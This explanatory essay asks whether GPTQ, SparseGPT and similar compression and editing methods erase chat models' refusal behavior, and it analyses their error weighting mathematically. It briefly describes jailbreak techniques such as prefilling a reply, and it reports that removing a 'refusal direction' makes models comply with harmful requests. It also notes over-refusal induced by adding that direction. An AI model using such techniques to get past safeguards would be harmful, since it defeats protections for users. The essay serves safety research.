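# Do covariance-weighted compression and editing methods erase rarely triggered safety behavior?

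## The argument that compression and editing could erase safety behavior

Large language models are usually modified after training, before they reach users. Engineers compress them to make them smaller, and cheaper or faster to run, and researchers edit them, for instance to replace an outdated fact. Many of the standard methods change the model while keeping its outputs or internal activity close to the original's on a sample of text. GPTQ and SparseGPT do this to compress models, MEMIT does it to edit facts, and LEACE does it to remove a chosen concept from a model's internal activity.

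The sample is usually ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles and web pages. Such text rarely triggers safety behavior, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb, because it contains few requests of that kind, if any. A method that measures closeness on the sample could therefore damage refusal and record almost no error. Whether compressed and edited chat models lose safety behavior for this reason depends on several claims, some mathematical and some empirical.

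### Weights, activations and linear layers

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the last vector into a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector as a running state to which each layer adds an update. An activation is the vector that a layer receives or produces for one token. Activations change with every input, while weights are numbers that training fixes. When a company releases a model for download, it releases these weights.

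Most weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer stores its weights in a table, the matrix W, and multiplies an incoming activation x by it. Each number in the output Wx is a weighted sum of the input numbers. For example, the weights 0.5 and −2 turn the activation (4, 0.5) into 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs. A feed-forward block is a pair of linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, and Ferrando and colleagues explain a common interpretation of it as a kind of memory. In this interpretation, the first layer detects patterns in the activation, and the second adds a stored vector for each pattern, in proportion to the strength of the match.

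An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. Activations have large values along some directions on nearly every token, while their values along others stay near zero except on unusual input. The energy along a direction v of length one is the average of (v·x)² over all the activations x in a sample. This equals vᵀHv, where the second-moment matrix H is the average of xxᵀ over the same sample, so H determines the energy along every direction. A rare direction is one with little energy in the sample.

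### What compression and editing change

The main reason to compress a model is its size. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights occupy 326 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor could hold when Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues wrote *GPTQ* (2022). Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, and the model shrinks to about a quarter of its 16-bit size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, and that people usually check only the copy's capability.

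The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which moves each weight to the closest allowed value. If the allowed values lie a step s apart with an offset z, the weight w becomes s × round((w − z)/s) + z. With a step of 0.1 and no offset, 0.237 becomes 0.2. This method needs no text. GPTQ instead runs a calibration set (a sample of text) through the model, records the activations, and chooses rounded values that keep each layer's output close to the original. Both are forms of post-training quantization, which *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from quantization-aware training, where developers simulate the rounding while they train. Post-training quantization is popular because it needs little data and computation. Frantar and colleagues say it typically takes a few thousand data samples and a few hours of computation, whereas retraining a model with billions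 of weights is extremely expensive. A build is one compressed copy of a model, with its own method, format and calibration set.

Pruning sets a share of the weights, called the sparsity, to zero. A zero weight adds nothing to the layer's output, so in principle the computer can skip it. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are, and structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers. Pruning saves memory and time less automatically than quantization does. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that with ordinary storage and software, unstructured pruning alone saves neither, because a stored zero takes up as many bits as any other number. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey for practitioners, nonetheless lists pruning among the most common compression methods, along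 with quantization and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

Fact editing updates individual facts in a model. For example, a model trained before an election keeps giving the old president's name, and retraining it to correct one fact would be wasteful. An editing method instead computes a small change to the weights of some feed-forward blocks so that the pattern for that country's presidency retrieves the new name, and it limits how much the change affects the layer's output on other text. Concept erasure removes information about an attribute, such as gender, from a model's activations until a simple classifier can no longer detect the attribute from them. Researchers use it to reduce bias or to find out whether a model relies on the attribute.

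### Safety behaviors and how researchers measure them

The argument is mainly about refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write in *XSTest* that, for many applications, a safe model has to decline unsafe questions and instructions. Developers train models to do this mostly in a late stage of training, with example conversations and human feedback. Jailbreak resistance means still refusing when the user disguises the request or tries to manipulate the model into answering. A jailbreak can be as simple as an added instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". Someone who runs the model on their own machine can go further and prefill the reply, which means writing its first few words and letting the model continue.

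Researchers usually report both behaviors as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. A judge decides whether each reply complies. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model, and different judges can disagree. A phrase search, for instance, is useless on a prefilled reply, because the tester has already written the part where a refusal would appear. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. A rate that counts the best of many attempts is a different quantity from a rate that counts one attempt per request. For compression, the cleanest comparison changes only the weights and keeps the prompts, the number of attempts and the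 judge the same.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts with minimal changes of wording. They label each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers replies that decline and then answer anyway. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer conversations, where the context, such as an ethics course, makes a question harmless. Compressed models need to be tested on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses more of both has become more reluctant in general, which is different from becoming better at telling them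 apart.

Honesty needs more care, because people easily confuse it with accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as saying something that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. An inaccurate model holds a false belief. To separate the two, they first put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, take the model's consistent answer as its belief, and compare that belief with the answer it gave under pressure. They argue that most truthfulness benchmarks mainly measure accuracy. A compressed model that has forgotten some facts could therefore score worse on those benchmarks without being less honest.

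Engineers usually measure general ability by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always divides its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 10. Engineers often compute perplexity on encyclopedia articles and also report the model's accuracy on question-answering tests. Because perplexity is an average over the tokens in a text, it has the same limitation as the calibration set. If the text contains no harmful requests, perplexity doesn't measure whether the model still refuses them.

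### The four premises

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, make a version of the argument. Quantization methods minimize reconstruction error, the difference between the outputs of the original and the compressed model, and in their view this error contains no signal that would prevent the loss of behavior from safety training. The version that concerns rare directions is more specific. It has four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion that people care about:

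1. The methods treat errors in rarely excited directions as cheap.
2. Safety behavior depends on such directions.
3. The resulting errors are large enough to change what the model does.
4. Safety therefore falls more than general ability.

Covariance-weighted methods penalize an error in proportion to how strongly typical activations excite it. GPTQ, for example, minimizes the squared difference between WX and ŴX, where X collects the calibration activations and Ŵ is the quantized matrix. Suppose that one error shifts a layer's output by 5 units on only one token in a thousand, while another shifts it by 0.2 units on every token. The rare, large error adds 25/1000 = 0.025 to the average squared error, and the small, constant one adds 0.04. Minimizing the average therefore favors the rare, large error, regardless of how it affects the reply. However, a small penalty for errors in rare directions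 doesn't guarantee that the method will make them.

The argument assumes that safety behavior depends on rare directions. Refusals are rare in encyclopedia text, but this does not show that the directions behind them are rare. The model might refuse using directions that it also uses for ordinary apologies, warnings or talk of crime. The calibration set would then protect refusal even if it contained no harmful requests. The obvious test uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and which researchers can use to strengthen or weaken refusal. Researchers would record the calibration activations, compute their energy along this direction, and compare it with the energy along other directions.

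The error may also be too small to change the model's behavior. Models tolerate a good deal of error, and one that refuses a request with near certainty may still refuse it after its internal scores shift. An error in a rare direction has no effect on ordinary text and matters only when a harmful request activates that direction. Testing for lost refusals therefore requires running compressed models on harmful requests, because neither the layer's error on the calibration set nor perplexity can show whether the model still refuses.

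Even if all of this holds, the conclusion does not quite follow. Damage to the mechanisms behind refusal could make a model refuse more or less often, and the weighting does not favor either outcome. General ability may also depend on rare directions, for instance when a model recalls obscure facts or writes in a language missing from the calibration set. Safety could also decline for reasons unrelated to the weighting. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even generic disturbances, such as noise in the weights or hardware faults, may be enough to degrade it. If so, quantization would be one such disturbance among many, and a loss of refusal would be weak evidence that the method's error weighting was responsible.

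### Three meanings of "disproportionately"

Writers often say that compression harms safety disproportionately, without saying in proportion to what. They most often mean that safety falls more than general ability does, which researchers test by measuring both on the original model and on the same compressed builds. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) classifies a build as a "hidden danger" if its quality score stays within 2 percentage points of the original's while its refusal rate drops by at least 10 points. A developer who checks only quality would approve such a build. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, because a point of refusal and a point of text quality have no common unit, and scores on a different ability test might have changed more.

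Compression or editing might also reduce safety behavior more than other rare behaviors. Testing this requires comparison behaviors that the calibration set triggers about as rarely as it triggers refusal, such as recalling obscure facts or answering in a less common language. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, ran a similar test on image classifiers. They trained 30 networks for each setting and tested whether each class's accuracy changed by a different proportion than overall accuracy. The same design would suit a language model, with refusal as one of several rare classes. Under the argument from rare directions, equally rare behaviors should suffer about equally, so a much larger loss of refusal would suggest some further cause.

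The strictest comparison, with an unweighted error of the same size, tests what causes a change in refusal. It requires matched perturbations, which are artificial changes to the weights that are as large as the compression error but have a different pattern. Kaya describes three such controls, based on the real error E, which is the quantized weights minus the original ones. The first subtracts E from the original weights, whereas quantization in effect adds it. The second shuffles the error values within small groups of 64 weights. The third replaces E with random noise, scaled to match the error in each row of the matrix. If refusal changes as much under these controls as in the real quantized model, the size of the error explains the change. Otherwise, the pattern matters.

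The pattern of weight errors can matter for reasons other than covariance weighting. Kaya's main builds use round-to-nearest, which has no calibration set and so doesn't weight errors by activations. Isolating the effect of weighting requires comparing a covariance-weighted build with an unweighted build that has the same format and the same size of weight error. If the weighting causes the harm, adding harmful requests to the calibration set should help, because it increases the penalty on errors in the directions those requests activate. If any error of that size does the same harm, changing the calibration set will help little, and the error itself must be reduced, usually by using more bits or setting fewer weights to zero.

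## How GPTQ and SparseGPT decide which errors matter

The first premise is that the methods penalize errors in rare directions only lightly, which anyone can check from their formulas. GPTQ and SparseGPT work through a model one linear layer at a time, and their measure of closeness to the layer's original output determines how heavily they penalize each error.

### The layer objective

GPTQ minimizes the squared difference between WX and ŴX, where the columns of X are the activations of the n calibration tokens. With Δ = W − Ŵ, this is ‖ΔX‖², the squared length of Δx summed over the tokens. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) minimizes the same quantity but requires a chosen share of the weights to be zero.

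The squared length of Δx equals tr(ΔxxᵀΔᵀ), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging over the tokens replaces xxᵀ with its average, which is the second-moment matrix H:

‖ΔX‖² / n = tr(ΔHΔᵀ)

Within a layer, the calibration text therefore matters only through H. Two samples with the same H would lead to the same compressed weights, whatever the texts were about. (Frantar and colleagues define H as a sum multiplied by two, but the constant cancels in every step below.)

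The trace is a sum with one term, dHdᵀ, for each row d of Δ, so each row of weights is a separate problem. H also has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, its eigenvectors, with energies E₁, E₂ and so on. In terms of these,

dHdᵀ = E₁(d·v₁)² + E₂(d·v₂)² + …

The objective multiplies each squared error by the energy of its direction, so an error of the same size along a direction with a thousandth of the energy adds a thousandth as much to the objective.

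A feature that appears on few tokens contributes little energy. Suppose it adds a vector of length a along the direction v on a share p of the tokens, and nothing else in the sample has a component along v. Then (v·x)² is a² on those tokens and zero on the others, so its average is p·a². (H also gains terms of size p·a that link v to whatever else is usually active on the same tokens, but they don't change the energy along v.) A feature of amplitude 10 on one token in a thousand has an energy of 0.1, compared with 1 for a feature of amplitude 1 on every token.

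Because the amplitude is squared, a rare feature can still have high energy if it is strong. A feature that appears on one token in a thousand needs to be about 32 times as strong as a constant feature to have the same energy. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that models above roughly 6 billion weights have a few features about 100 times larger than typical activation values. A feature of that size would have ten times the energy of an ordinary constant feature even at that frequency. Damage to a rare feature therefore counts as a small error only if the feature is also fairly weak, and whether the features behind refusal are weak has to be measured.

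### How GPTQ rounds a layer

Finding the best rounded weights is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently for large layers. GPTQ uses a shortcut that handles the weights of a row one after another:

1. Round the current weight to the nearest allowed value.
2. Adjust all the weights that are still unrounded, so that they cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
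3. Go to the next weight, at its adjusted value, and repeat.

The adjustment has an exact formula. Let r be the change that rounding made to weight q. GPTQ needs the change δ to the whole row that has the smallest cost δᵀHδ while its entry for weight q equals r. At the minimum, no further change to an unrounded weight can reduce the cost, so Hδ must be zero everywhere except at position q. This gives

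δ = r × (column q of H⁻¹) / [H⁻¹]qq, at a cost of r² / [H⁻¹]qq

where H covers only the weights that were unrounded at the start of the step. The formula comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993.

*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restates the adjustment as a linear least-squares problem. GPTQ uses the inputs whose weights are still unrounded to approximate the contribution lost by rounding. The quantity 1/[H⁻¹]qq is the part of input q's energy that cannot be predicted from the other unrounded inputs. If two inputs almost always vary together, this part is tiny, and a weight on one can replace a weight on the other with almost no added error. The replacement fails on tokens where the two inputs diverge, but such tokens hardly affect H if they are rare.

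H depends only on the layer's inputs, so GPTQ can process every row in the same column order and invert H only once. This shortcut made GPTQ practical for models with 175 billion weights, which it can compress in about four hours on one graphics processor. Before inverting H, GPTQ adds a constant λ, equal to 1% of the average diagonal entry, to each diagonal entry. Frantar and colleagues introduced this step, called damping, to avoid numerical errors, but it also affects how much errors in rare directions count.

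GPTQ collects each layer's input activations from the partly quantized model, after rounding the earlier layers. It then compares the old and new weights' outputs on these inputs. If rounding in an early layer has weakened a rare feature, GPTQ uses the weakened version as the reference for later layers. Qronos, a newer method that Zhang and colleagues also analyze, instead compares each layer's output with that of the original model.

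The adjustment works very well on ordinary text. Frantar and colleagues tested OPT-175B, an open model from 2022, on encyclopedia articles, where the uncompressed model has a perplexity of 8.34. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest raised the perplexity to 10.54 and GPTQ raised it to 8.37. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest raised it to about 7,300, which made the model useless, while GPTQ raised it to 8.68. The researchers also wrote that the effect of compression on secondary measures, particularly bias, should be studied thoroughly.

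### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer has one output and two weights, (0.4, 0.4), and each weight must be quantized to a whole number. The input is (1, 1) on 99.9% of tokens and (1, −1) on the remaining 0.1%. The original layer outputs 0.8 on the typical input and 0 on the rare one.

Round-to-nearest sets both weights to 0, so the output is always 0. The error is 0.8 on the typical input and 0 on the rare one. The average squared error is 0.999 × 0.64 ≈ 0.639.

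GPTQ starts from H, whose diagonal entries are both 0.999 + 0.001 = 1 and whose off-diagonal entries are both 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. The two input coordinates are therefore almost interchangeable in the sample. GPTQ rounds the first weight from 0.4 to 0 and, ignoring damping, raises the second by 0.4 × 0.998 to 0.7992. This reduces the error on the typical input to 0.0008 but increases the error on the rare input from 0 to 0.7992. GPTQ then rounds the second weight to 1. The weights (0, 1) output 1 on the typical input, an error of 0.2, and −1 on the rare input, an error of 1. The average squared error is 0.999 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.041, about a sixteenth of that from round-to-nearest.

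GPTQ tries to minimize average error, and no pair of whole numbers has a lower average error than the pair it chose, though (1, 0) ties with it. The adjustment step moved error out of the common direction and into the rare one, where it counts a thousandth as much toward the average. It also left the weights further from their original values, at a squared distance of 0.52, compared with 0.32 for round-to-nearest.

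The direction of the rare error depends on the column order, which is arbitrary. If GPTQ processes the second weight first, it ends with (1, 0) and outputs +1 on the rare input instead of −1. If this output controlled refusal, one order would strengthen refusal and the other would weaken it.

*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh et al., 2025) describes the same process geometrically. Each choice of rounded weights produces a particular set of outputs on the calibration tokens, and these possible outputs form a lattice, a regular but usually slanted grid of points. The original outputs lie between the points, and the task is to find a lattice point close to them. The paper proves that GPTQ, run from the last column to the first, is identical to an algorithm that László Babai published for this problem in 1986. *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (Birnick,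 2025) independently gives a shorter proof of the equivalence.

In the example, one can plot the outputs with the typical input on one axis and the rare input on the other. When both axes have the same scale, the outputs of (0, 0) are closer to the target than those of (0, 1), at distances of 0.80 and 1.02. But the objective scales each axis by the square root of the input's share of tokens, which makes the rare axis about 32 times shorter than the typical one. The distances become 0.80 and 0.20, so (0, 1) is closer.

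Chen and colleagues show that GPTQ has the same upper limit on error as Babai's algorithm, as long as no weight falls outside the range of allowed values. But this limit applies to the total error over all calibration tokens, and Zhang and colleagues constructed inputs and weights for which GPTQ's entire error falls on a single token. They point out that one large error can change which token a model ranks first, even when the total is small. They propose rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the expected value unchanged, and prove that this limits the error on every calibration token with high probability.

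### The average over all starting weights

Round-to-nearest looks unusually good on the rare input with weights (0.4, 0.4) because its two rounding errors happen to cancel there. With weights (0.4, −0.4), they would cancel on the typical input instead. Averaging over all possible starting weights would give a fairer comparison.

Rounding errors are then spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with an average square of 1/12. Under round-to-nearest, the two errors are independent, and the average squared output error is 2/12 on both inputs. Under GPTQ, it falls to about 1/12 on the typical input and rises to about 5/12 on the rare one. GPTQ therefore still shifts error from the typical input to the rare one, but the effect is much smaller than a change from 0 to 1.

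Some transfer is unavoidable for any method that beats round-to-nearest in this way. As the starting weights vary, the errors from rounding two weights to nearest fill a square with sides of length 1. GPTQ's errors fill a slanted parallelogram with the same area, narrow along the typical direction and long along the rare one. The area stays the same because GPTQ only shifts later weights by amounts that depend on the earlier errors, which slants the square like a stack of cards pushed sideways. The same holds for volume with more weights, so GPTQ can make errors smaller along some directions only by making them larger along others.

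How much GPTQ gains from this on ordinary text depends on how well a layer's inputs predict one another. *QuIP* (2023) measures this by comparing tr(H), the total energy of the inputs, with tr(D), the sum of the unpredictable energy left at each step, 1/[H⁻¹]qq. If rounding errors are evenly spread, tr(D)/tr(H) equals GPTQ's average error divided by that of round-to-nearest. This ratio is 0.50 in the two-weight example and was at most 0.65 in OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. The inputs to real layers are therefore correlated enough for GPTQ to move a substantial amount of error.

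### How SparseGPT removes weights

SparseGPT applies the same formulas to pruning. Removing a weight is the same as rounding it to zero, so r = −w, and the error left after the best adjustment is w²/[H⁻¹]qq. Removing a weight adds little error if the weight is small, if its input has little energy, or if its input is predictable from the other inputs.

Frantar and Alistarh go through the columns from left to right. For each block of 128 columns, they compute how much error removing each weight would add and mark the weights that would add the least, for example half of them at 50% sparsity. They then set the marked weights to zero column by column, adjusting the weights further right in the same row after each removal. The remaining weights keep the values that earlier adjustments gave them. The result is an approximation because a removal can't change the columns to its left. In the first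 half of a 2.7-billion-weight OPT model, the error was typically about 20% higher than with the exact adjustment for the same removed weights.

In the two-weight example, removing the first weight adds only 0.16 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0006 to the average squared error, because the second input predicts the first almost perfectly. SparseGPT sets the first weight to 0 and raises the second from 0.4 to 0.7992. It does not round the second weight, so the errors stay at 0.0008 on the typical input and 0.7992 on the rare one. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second would give an error of 0.4 on both inputs, so the adjustment nearly eliminates the typical error but almost doubles the rare one.

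SparseGPT's benefit on ordinary text is as clear as GPTQ's. At 50% sparsity, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.21 on encyclopedia articles, slightly better than the original's 8.35. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and ignores the activations, gave a perplexity of about 43,000.

### Methods that use less of H

Wanda, the pruning method of Sun and colleagues, uses calibration activations more simply. It multiplies each weight's absolute value by the size of its input channel. A channel is one position in the activation vector, and its size is the square root of its summed squares over the calibration tokens. Within each row, Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score for removing a weight becomes the square of Wanda's score without damping and with only the diagonal of H. The diagonal contains each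 channel's summed squares, and the other entries describe how channels vary together.

Wanda can still damage rare features if they have their own channel. Suppose a channel has the value 10 on one token in a thousand and is zero otherwise. Its mean square is 0.1, so its root mean square is about 0.32, and a weight of 1 on it scores 0.32. A weight of 0.4 on a channel that always equals 1 scores 0.4. Wanda therefore removes the larger weight first, which magnitude pruning would have kept, and this changes the output by 10 on the rare token.

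Wanda cannot detect a rare combination of common channels, such as (1, −1) in the two-weight example. Both channels have the same size and both weights have the same score, so Wanda removes one weight arbitrarily and makes an error of 0.4 on either input. This limitation makes little difference on standard question-answering tests. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA at 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues report an average accuracy of 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT, compared with 46.9% for magnitude pruning and 60.0% for the original model.

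AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, does something similar for rounding. *AWQ* (2023) reports that some weights matter much more than others, and the method protects them by scaling. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights of an important channel by a factor and divides the channel's activations by the same factor to compensate. The rounding error stays about as large as before, but the division shrinks its effect on the output. According to *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* (Lv, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the factors follow the average activation of each channel, and a search sets how strongly they apply by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest output error on the calibration set. The search uses the layer's full output error, but it tunes only the overall strength, so it cannot trade errors between individual weights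 as GPTQ does. In the two-weight example, both channels get the same factor, which stretches the weights and the grid alike and leaves the rounding unchanged.

AWQ performs much better than plain rounding at 3 bits. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has an original perplexity of 6.8, Lv and colleagues measured 12.1 for round-to-nearest and 8.2 for AWQ. They also criticize AWQ for using information only from the current layer, because a channel with small activations may matter a lot to later layers. The same criticism applies to GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda, which also don't measure how an error affects the model's final output.

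Round-to-nearest minimizes the change to each weight, which is the right choice if every direction has the same energy. The following table compares the methods on the two-weight example without damping, assuming that the pruning methods remove the first weight.

| Method | What it uses from the activations | New weights | Error on typical input | Error on rare input | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
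| Round-to-nearest | Nothing | (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.639 |
| AWQ | Channel sizes, plus a search for the scaling strength | (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.639 |
| GPTQ | All of H | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.041 |
| Magnitude pruning | Nothing | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| Wanda | Channel sizes | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| SparseGPT | All of H | (0, 0.799) | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.0006 |

Only GPTQ and SparseGPT, which use all of H and adjust the remaining weights, move error from typical inputs to rare ones. Comparing GPTQ with AWQ, or SparseGPT with Wanda, therefore tests something narrower than comparing GPTQ or SparseGPT with a method that uses no calibration set.

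### Damping and the size of real layers

Damping sets a minimum penalty for errors in rare directions. Birnick shows that adding λ to the diagonal of H has the same effect as adding artificial calibration inputs that each activate a single channel. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to penalizing the output error plus λ times the squared change in the weights. At the default setting, every direction counts as if it had at least 1% of the average energy, even if the sample never activates it. With a very large λ, GPTQ turns into round-to-nearest.

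In the two-weight example, the default λ is 0.01. It raises the energy along the rare direction sixfold, from 0.002 to 0.012, but the typical direction still counts about 170 times as much. The second weight moves to 0.795 instead of 0.799 and still rounds to 1. Damping would have to be about 300 times the default to bring back (0, 0).

Damping has more effect when GPTQ uses a quiet channel to correct errors in a loud one. Suppose the weights are (0.4, 0), the typical input is (1, 0.1), and the rare input, again on 0.1% of tokens, is (0, 1). After GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, the second has to change a lot to compensate, because its typical input is so small. It moves by 3.6 steps without damping and by 2.5 steps with the default amount, and on the rare input this entire change appears as error. Such cases may be common, since GPTQ has an option, described by Chen and colleagues, that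 processes the channels with the most energy first and so leaves the quiet ones to absorb the corrections. Zhang and colleagues show that with the default damping, if no weight leaves the allowed range, the total change to a row is at most about ten times the largest change that round-to-nearest could make.

Frantar and Alistarh tested different amounts of damping for SparseGPT on the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Values from 0.1% to 10% of the average diagonal entry gave similar perplexity, and only very high values made it clearly worse. This leaves some room to increase damping without hurting performance on ordinary text. They didn't test whether doing so helps on rare inputs.

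Real layers also have thousands of weights per row, so the displaced error can spread across many directions, rather than falling on a single rare direction as in the two-weight example. Suppose a row has 4,000 weights, and GPTQ makes errors ten times smaller along 100 common directions. By the volume argument, errors along the other 3,900 directions must then grow, but only by a geometric average of about 6%. The growth may be uneven, and it is probably larger along directions that closely resemble a common one, as (0, 1) and (1, 0) resemble (1, 1). Because the volume argument gives only an average, the error along any particular direction, such as the refusal direction, has to be measured.

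Errors also tend to average out when a feature spreads over many channels. Suppose a row has 4,096 weights, each one rounding step in size, and their signs all match the feature, so their contributions add up. The row's response to the feature is then 64 steps times the feature's amplitude. Independent rounding errors partly cancel, and their combined effect is typically about 0.3 steps times the amplitude, or less than 0.5% of the response. This estimate is too optimistic for GPTQ, which deliberately makes errors depend on one another, but it shows that a layer can preserve a strong, widely spread feature even if the objective gives the feature almost no weight.

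Finally, rare inputs usually share directions with common ones. If the rare input in the original example is (1, 0.5) instead of (1, −1), most of it lies along the typical direction. The original weights output 0.6 on this input. GPTQ still chooses (0, 1), which outputs 0.5, for an error of 0.1. Round-to-nearest outputs 0, for an error of 0.6. GPTQ now does better on the rare input too, even though that input is just as rare as before.

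The expected squared error on any other kind of text is dH′dᵀ, where H′ is the second-moment matrix of that text. Zhang and colleagues write this as the error on the calibration set plus a correction, d(H′ − H)dᵀ. For harmful requests, the correction is large only if their activations have much more energy than those of the calibration text in the directions where the compressed weights are wrong.

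## Whether rarely triggered behavior lies in rarely used directions

GPTQ and SparseGPT penalize errors in rare directions lightly, which threatens refusal only if refusal depends on such directions. The directions behind refusal could have substantial energy even though harmful requests are rare, safety training may change the weights only slightly, and a small disturbance can sometimes tip a model from refusing to complying.

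### Four properties that can occur separately

A rarely triggered behavior can still use a high-energy direction. Suppose a model refuses when a feature that roughly means "crime" exceeds 6. The feature equals 3 on a tenth of the tokens in ordinary text, such as news and novels, and 10 on harmful requests, which the calibration set doesn't contain. On the ordinary text alone, the direction has an energy of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, nearly as much as a feature that equals 1 on every token. GPTQ would therefore protect it about as well as any other direction. The feature's values on both kinds of text are well away from the threshold, and training may have changed the weights a lot to build this refusal mechanism.

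A direction can also have little energy and serve a very common behavior. Suppose a channel equals 0.01 on half of all tokens and −0.01 on the rest, and a weight of 1,000 turns this into a score of 10 or −10 for starting a new word. The channel's energy is 0.0001, but the model uses it at every step. The resulting decisions are clear-cut, and training had to move the weight far from zero.

A small weight change can alter common behavior. Suppose developers train a model to write curly quotation marks instead of straight ones, and a feature activates with amplitude 100 wherever a quotation mark belongs. Changing one weight by 0.05 then raises the curly mark's score by 5, which multiplies its odds over the straight mark by about 150. Quotation marks are common, the feature has high energy, and the model now prefers the curly mark by a wide margin.

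A behavior can have a narrow margin without having any of the other properties. For example, in a sentence where either word would do, a model may give "big" a probability of 51% and "large" 49%, so a slight error would reverse the choice. Yet the model learned both words from a huge amount of text and uses strong features to choose between them.

The argument from rare directions holds only if refusal has few triggers in the calibration set and depends on low-energy directions. A separate risk is that, if safety training changed the weights only slightly, rounding could erase the change. With a step of 0.1, 0.237 and 0.242 both round to 0.2. But a shift of 0.005 pushes about 5% of weights across a rounding boundary, and those weights move by a full step, so over thousands of weights the change survives on average, with added noise. Round-to-nearest carries the same risk, so the risk does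 not come from covariance weighting. Behavior with a narrow margin is likewise vulnerable to errors of any kind, whichever method is used.

If anything, a small weight update with a large effect suggests a strong input. Changing the weights by Δ changes a layer's output by Δx, where x is the layer's input, so a small Δ has a large effect only if x is large or later layers amplify the change. But the input could be strong on harmful requests and absent everywhere else, and its energy would then be zero in a calibration set with no harmful requests.

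### Backdoors as a comparison case

A backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network, is a simpler example of behavior that ordinary inputs don't trigger. For instance, a face recognition system might identify anyone who wears a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person, and work normally otherwise. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found that backdoors can occupy neurons that barely activate on clean images. They ranked neurons by their average activation on clean images and removed the least active ones first. This could disable a backdoor while mostly preserving ordinary accuracy. The argument predicts the same kind of loss for refusal.

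However, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid this defense by training the backdoor into neurons that clean images use. Removing the neurons that clean images rarely activate then leaves the backdoor in place, so they added a round of training on clean images to the defense. The trigger is equally rare in both versions of the attack, which differ only in training. Refusal training, which usually happens alongside training on ordinary requests, could likewise use common directions, rarely used ones, or both.

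### How much energy the refusal direction has

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at several layers and token positions. They used the difference that best controlled refusal as the model's refusal direction. Removing this direction from a model's activations made it comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

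General ability changed little after the direction was removed. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on grade-school math. This suggests that ordinary tasks don't depend much on the direction, which gives the argument some support. But Arditi and colleagues selected each direction partly because removing it had little effect on other behavior, which makes small changes like these more likely. Removing a direction with a lot of energy may also have little effect on general ability.

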